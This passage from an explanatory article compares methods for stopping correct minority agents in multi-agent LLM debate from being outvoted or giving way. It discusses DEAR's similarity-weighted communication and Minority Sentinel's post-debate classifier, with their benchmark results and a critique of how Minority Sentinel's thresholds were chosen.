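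2. It converts the similarities into a weight for each peer and an uncertainty score for each agent.
3. The first network decides, for every pair, whether one agent will read the other's response.
4. The second network sets how random each agent's next response will be.

Each agent adds up its similarities to all its peers, then adds the number of agents. The weight it gives a peer is its similarity to that peer divided by this total, and its uncertainty is the number of agents divided by the same total.

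Suppose two of three agents agree, with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to the third. The third agent gives each peer a weight of 0.6 ÷ 4.2, or 0.14, and has an uncertainty of 0.71. The other two give each other a weight of 0.20, give the third 0.13, and have an uncertainty of 0.67. These weights and uncertainties are the same whichever side is right.

The networks learn how to use them through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the debate ends in the correct answer. The first network also receives each agent's identity. The agents had different roles, such as fact-checker or careful reader, so the network may learn which patterns of agreement to distrust and also that one agent is more reliable than the others.

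Wu and colleagues measured harmful conformity and beneficial correction with three copies of Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Harmful conformity, plain debate | Harmful conformity, DEAR | Beneficial correction, plain debate | Beneficial correction, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
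| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Harmful conformity fell and beneficial correction rose on all four benchmarks. Making agents more stubborn would have lowered both rates, so these results suggest that the system treats correct and mistaken minorities differently. CortexDebate, an older method that uses confidence to decide which responses agents read, also reduced harmful conformity on every benchmark, but it lowered beneficial correction from 73.9% to 59.6% on MATH-500 and from 79.3% to 68.3% on TruthfulQA.

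The exact rates are uncertain because wrong majorities were rare on the easier benchmarks. Wu and colleagues used 400 GSM8K questions, and the vote before debate was right on 93% of them, so a correct agent could have faced a wrong majority at the start on at most about 28 questions.

DEAR was more accurate than both plain debate and the vote before debate. These averages for Qwen3-8B cover four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of other questions:

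| Method | Mathematics | Tokens per problem | Other questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Plain debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

Because its agents read fewer responses, DEAR used about a third as many tokens as plain debate, but about two and a half times as many as the vote. A vote over 16 attempts per question scored 66.6% on mathematics and 66.9% on the other questions, which did not close the gap. Training the two networks took about four to five hours per question type on one desktop graphics card.

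With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR raised average accuracy from plain debate's 49.3% to 62.6% on mathematics and from 61.7% to 68.3% on other questions. The tests used at most 100 questions per benchmark. They compared DEAR only with other forms of debate, so they do not show how much it gained over a vote.

One debate shows how the system can protect a correct agent. The agents had to use a formula for the size of a Feynman diagram, a drawing that physicists use to calculate how particles interact, to work out how many loops the diagram contained. Each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so the formula's factor of 1/(4π)⁶ means there are three loops. One agent answered three, but the other two mistook the exponent for the number of loops and answered six.

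DEAR prevented the correct agent from reading its peers' responses in the next round and kept the randomness of its output low. The other two agents read all the responses and generated their output with much more randomness. One of them found the mistake in that round, and the other found it in the round after.

If the lone agent had been wrong, isolation would have cut it off for a round from the responses that could have corrected it. Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so the rates in the table are better evidence of how often the system isolates the right agent.

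### Overturning the vote

A correct agent can also keep its answer throughout the debate and still be outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel*, Chuan He and colleagues describe a program that decides after the debate whether to overturn the majority. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered independently and then debated for two rounds. The researchers prompted them not to change an answer just because others disagreed.

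Of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, 686 ended in a 2–1 vote. The minority was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and choosing the minority answer whenever it was correct would have raised this to 84.3%.

Minority Sentinel describes each split debate with 22 features in three groups:

- Ten record how the agents behaved, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
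- Four describe the vote, such as how many different answers the agents gave in round 0.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without the correct answer. It scores the reasoning from 1 to 5, notes any errors that the minority found, and counts agents that switched without giving a real reason.

A program called LightGBM uses these features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. It builds a series of small decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the ones before it. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, Minority Sentinel adopts the minority's answer. For each benchmark, Chuan He and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gain while preserving at least 95% of correct majorities. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 on GSM8K to 0.94 on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

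They compared this with GPT-4o reading the full debate and choosing the answer itself:

| Method | Votes overturned | Rightly | Wrongly | Precision | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 48 | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 164 | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Always choosing the minority | 686 | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |

Precision is the share of overturned decisions that the method was right to overturn. GPT-4o rescued almost twice as many correct minorities as Minority Sentinel but wrongly overturned ten times as many votes.

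A method that overturns decisions has to be right more than half the time to produce a net gain. Out of 100 overturned decisions, Minority Sentinel would fix about 81 wrong ones and reverse about 19 correct ones, for a net gain of 62. GPT-4o would fix about 43 wrong ones and reverse about 57 correct ones, for a net loss of 14.

With a high threshold, the method keeps its precision up by overturning decisions only in the clearest cases. Suppose a lower threshold led it to overturn another 100 decisions, 43 of them correctly. Its precision would be a respectable 62% (124 of 200), but its net gain would fall from 62 to 48 because more of the added changes would be wrong than right. Lowering the threshold helps only while the additional changes are more likely to be right than wrong.

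If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, the best threshold would be 0.5. But a single threshold for all six benchmarks improved accuracy only when set above about 0.6, and it worked best at 0.81. The classifier was therefore overconfident, and many minorities it rated as more likely right than wrong were wrong.

The reported gain is probably too high. Chuan He and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on separate data, but they chose each threshold using the same predictions on which they reported the results. They acknowledge that this risks fitting the thresholds to chance, especially on the smaller benchmarks. With one threshold for all the benchmarks, the gain fell from 1.71 to 1.08 points. The positive result on every benchmark is also less impressive than it sounds, because they could always choose a threshold that left nearly every vote unchanged, as on WinoGrande,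 where the program overturned only one.

The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven, because the classifier learned from debates with known answers and had thresholds tuned to avoid losses, while GPT-4o had neither advantage. A judge that gave a probability and acted only when very confident might have done better.

The count of wrongly overturned votes is also probably too high, because it treats the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong. On a question with more than two options, both sides can be wrong. If the majority had been right in all 511, split votes would have been right 74.5% of the time and unanimous ones 74.2%. Unanimous votes are normally more reliable, so in some of these splits both sides were probably wrong. Overturning the majority in those splits would not have lost a correct answer, so GPT-4o's loss would be smaller than reported.

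The agents' behaviour seems to provide most of the useful information. Without GPT-4o's eight ratings, the classifier still gained 1.43 points, and with only the ten behavioural features it gained 1.25. Leaving out the ratings saves a call to GPT-4o for each split, but the classifier still needs a collection of split debates with known answers.

However, the program can make mistakes when it relies on agents' behaviour. In six of its nine mistakes, the minority agent was GPT-4o-mini, which had been prompted to be a rigorous auditor and to resist groupthink. An agent that holds its position because of its instructions can look much like one that is right.

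Minority Sentinel acts after the agents have finished debating, so it cannot stop a mistaken agent from accepting a correction. It can do comparable harm by overturning a correct majority, which it did at most nine times. It also cannot recover an answer that every agent has abandoned. In a panel like Shu's, where nearly every vote was unanimous after one exchange, it would have almost no minority answers to recover.

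### What tells the system that the minority is right?

| Remedy | What it uses to recognise a correct minority | Added cost | Effect on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied start | Nothing | Twice as many round 0 answers | Can weaken a correct majority |
| Stated confidence | The agents' own certainty | Training on questions with known answers | More wrong answers corrected overall |
| Hidden labels | Nothing | None beyond a new prompt | Fewer corrections, but a larger fall in harmful changes |
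| DEAR | Patterns of similarity, and which agent is which | Training on questions with known answers, and more tokens than a vote | More beneficial corrections |
| Minority Sentinel | The agents' behaviour, and GPT-4o's ratings | Debates with known answers, and GPT-4o calls | Overturns a few correct majorities |

A varied start and hidden labels give dissenting answers a better chance but don't identify the correct ones, so they rely on the agents to recognise a good answer. The other remedies depend on finding a sign that separates correct minorities from mistaken ones, and the figures from Minority Sentinel show how strong that sign has to be.

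In its 686 split debates, there were 2.9 wrong minorities for every correct one. A sign that appeared equally often in both groups would therefore be wrong about three times out of four. Overturning the vote pays only if the sign is more than 2.9 times as common among correct minorities as among wrong ones:

| Method | Correct minorities it chose | Wrong minorities it chose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
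| GPT-4o as judge | 40.0% | 18.4% | 2.2 |
| Minority Sentinel | 22.3% | 1.8% | 12.7 |

GPT-4o was more than twice as likely to side with a correct minority as with a wrong one, but this was not enough to offset the larger number of wrong minorities. The ratio needed to offset them varies with the questions. A ratio just above 1.1 would be enough on CommonsenseQA, where 47% of minorities were right, but it would have to exceed 6 on WinoGrande, where 14% were right.

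An agent's confidence, similarity to its peers and persistence are indirect signs that its answer is correct, because none of them tests the answer. Refuting errors in a response or running a program before the debate can test the answer, at least on some tasks. Minority Sentinel also did best where arguments are easiest to check. On GSM8K, it overturned 11 votes and was right every time. On CommonsenseQA, where several answers can seem reasonable, it was right on three of five.

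Signs learned from one kind of question may also be less reliable on another. Wu and colleagues trained DEAR on mathematics using GPT-4o-mini and tested it on TruthfulQA, where it scored 76.0%. Plain debate scored 72.0%, and a version of DEAR trained on science questions scored 83.5%, so about two thirds of the science-trained version's improvement over plain debate depended on training with more similar questions.
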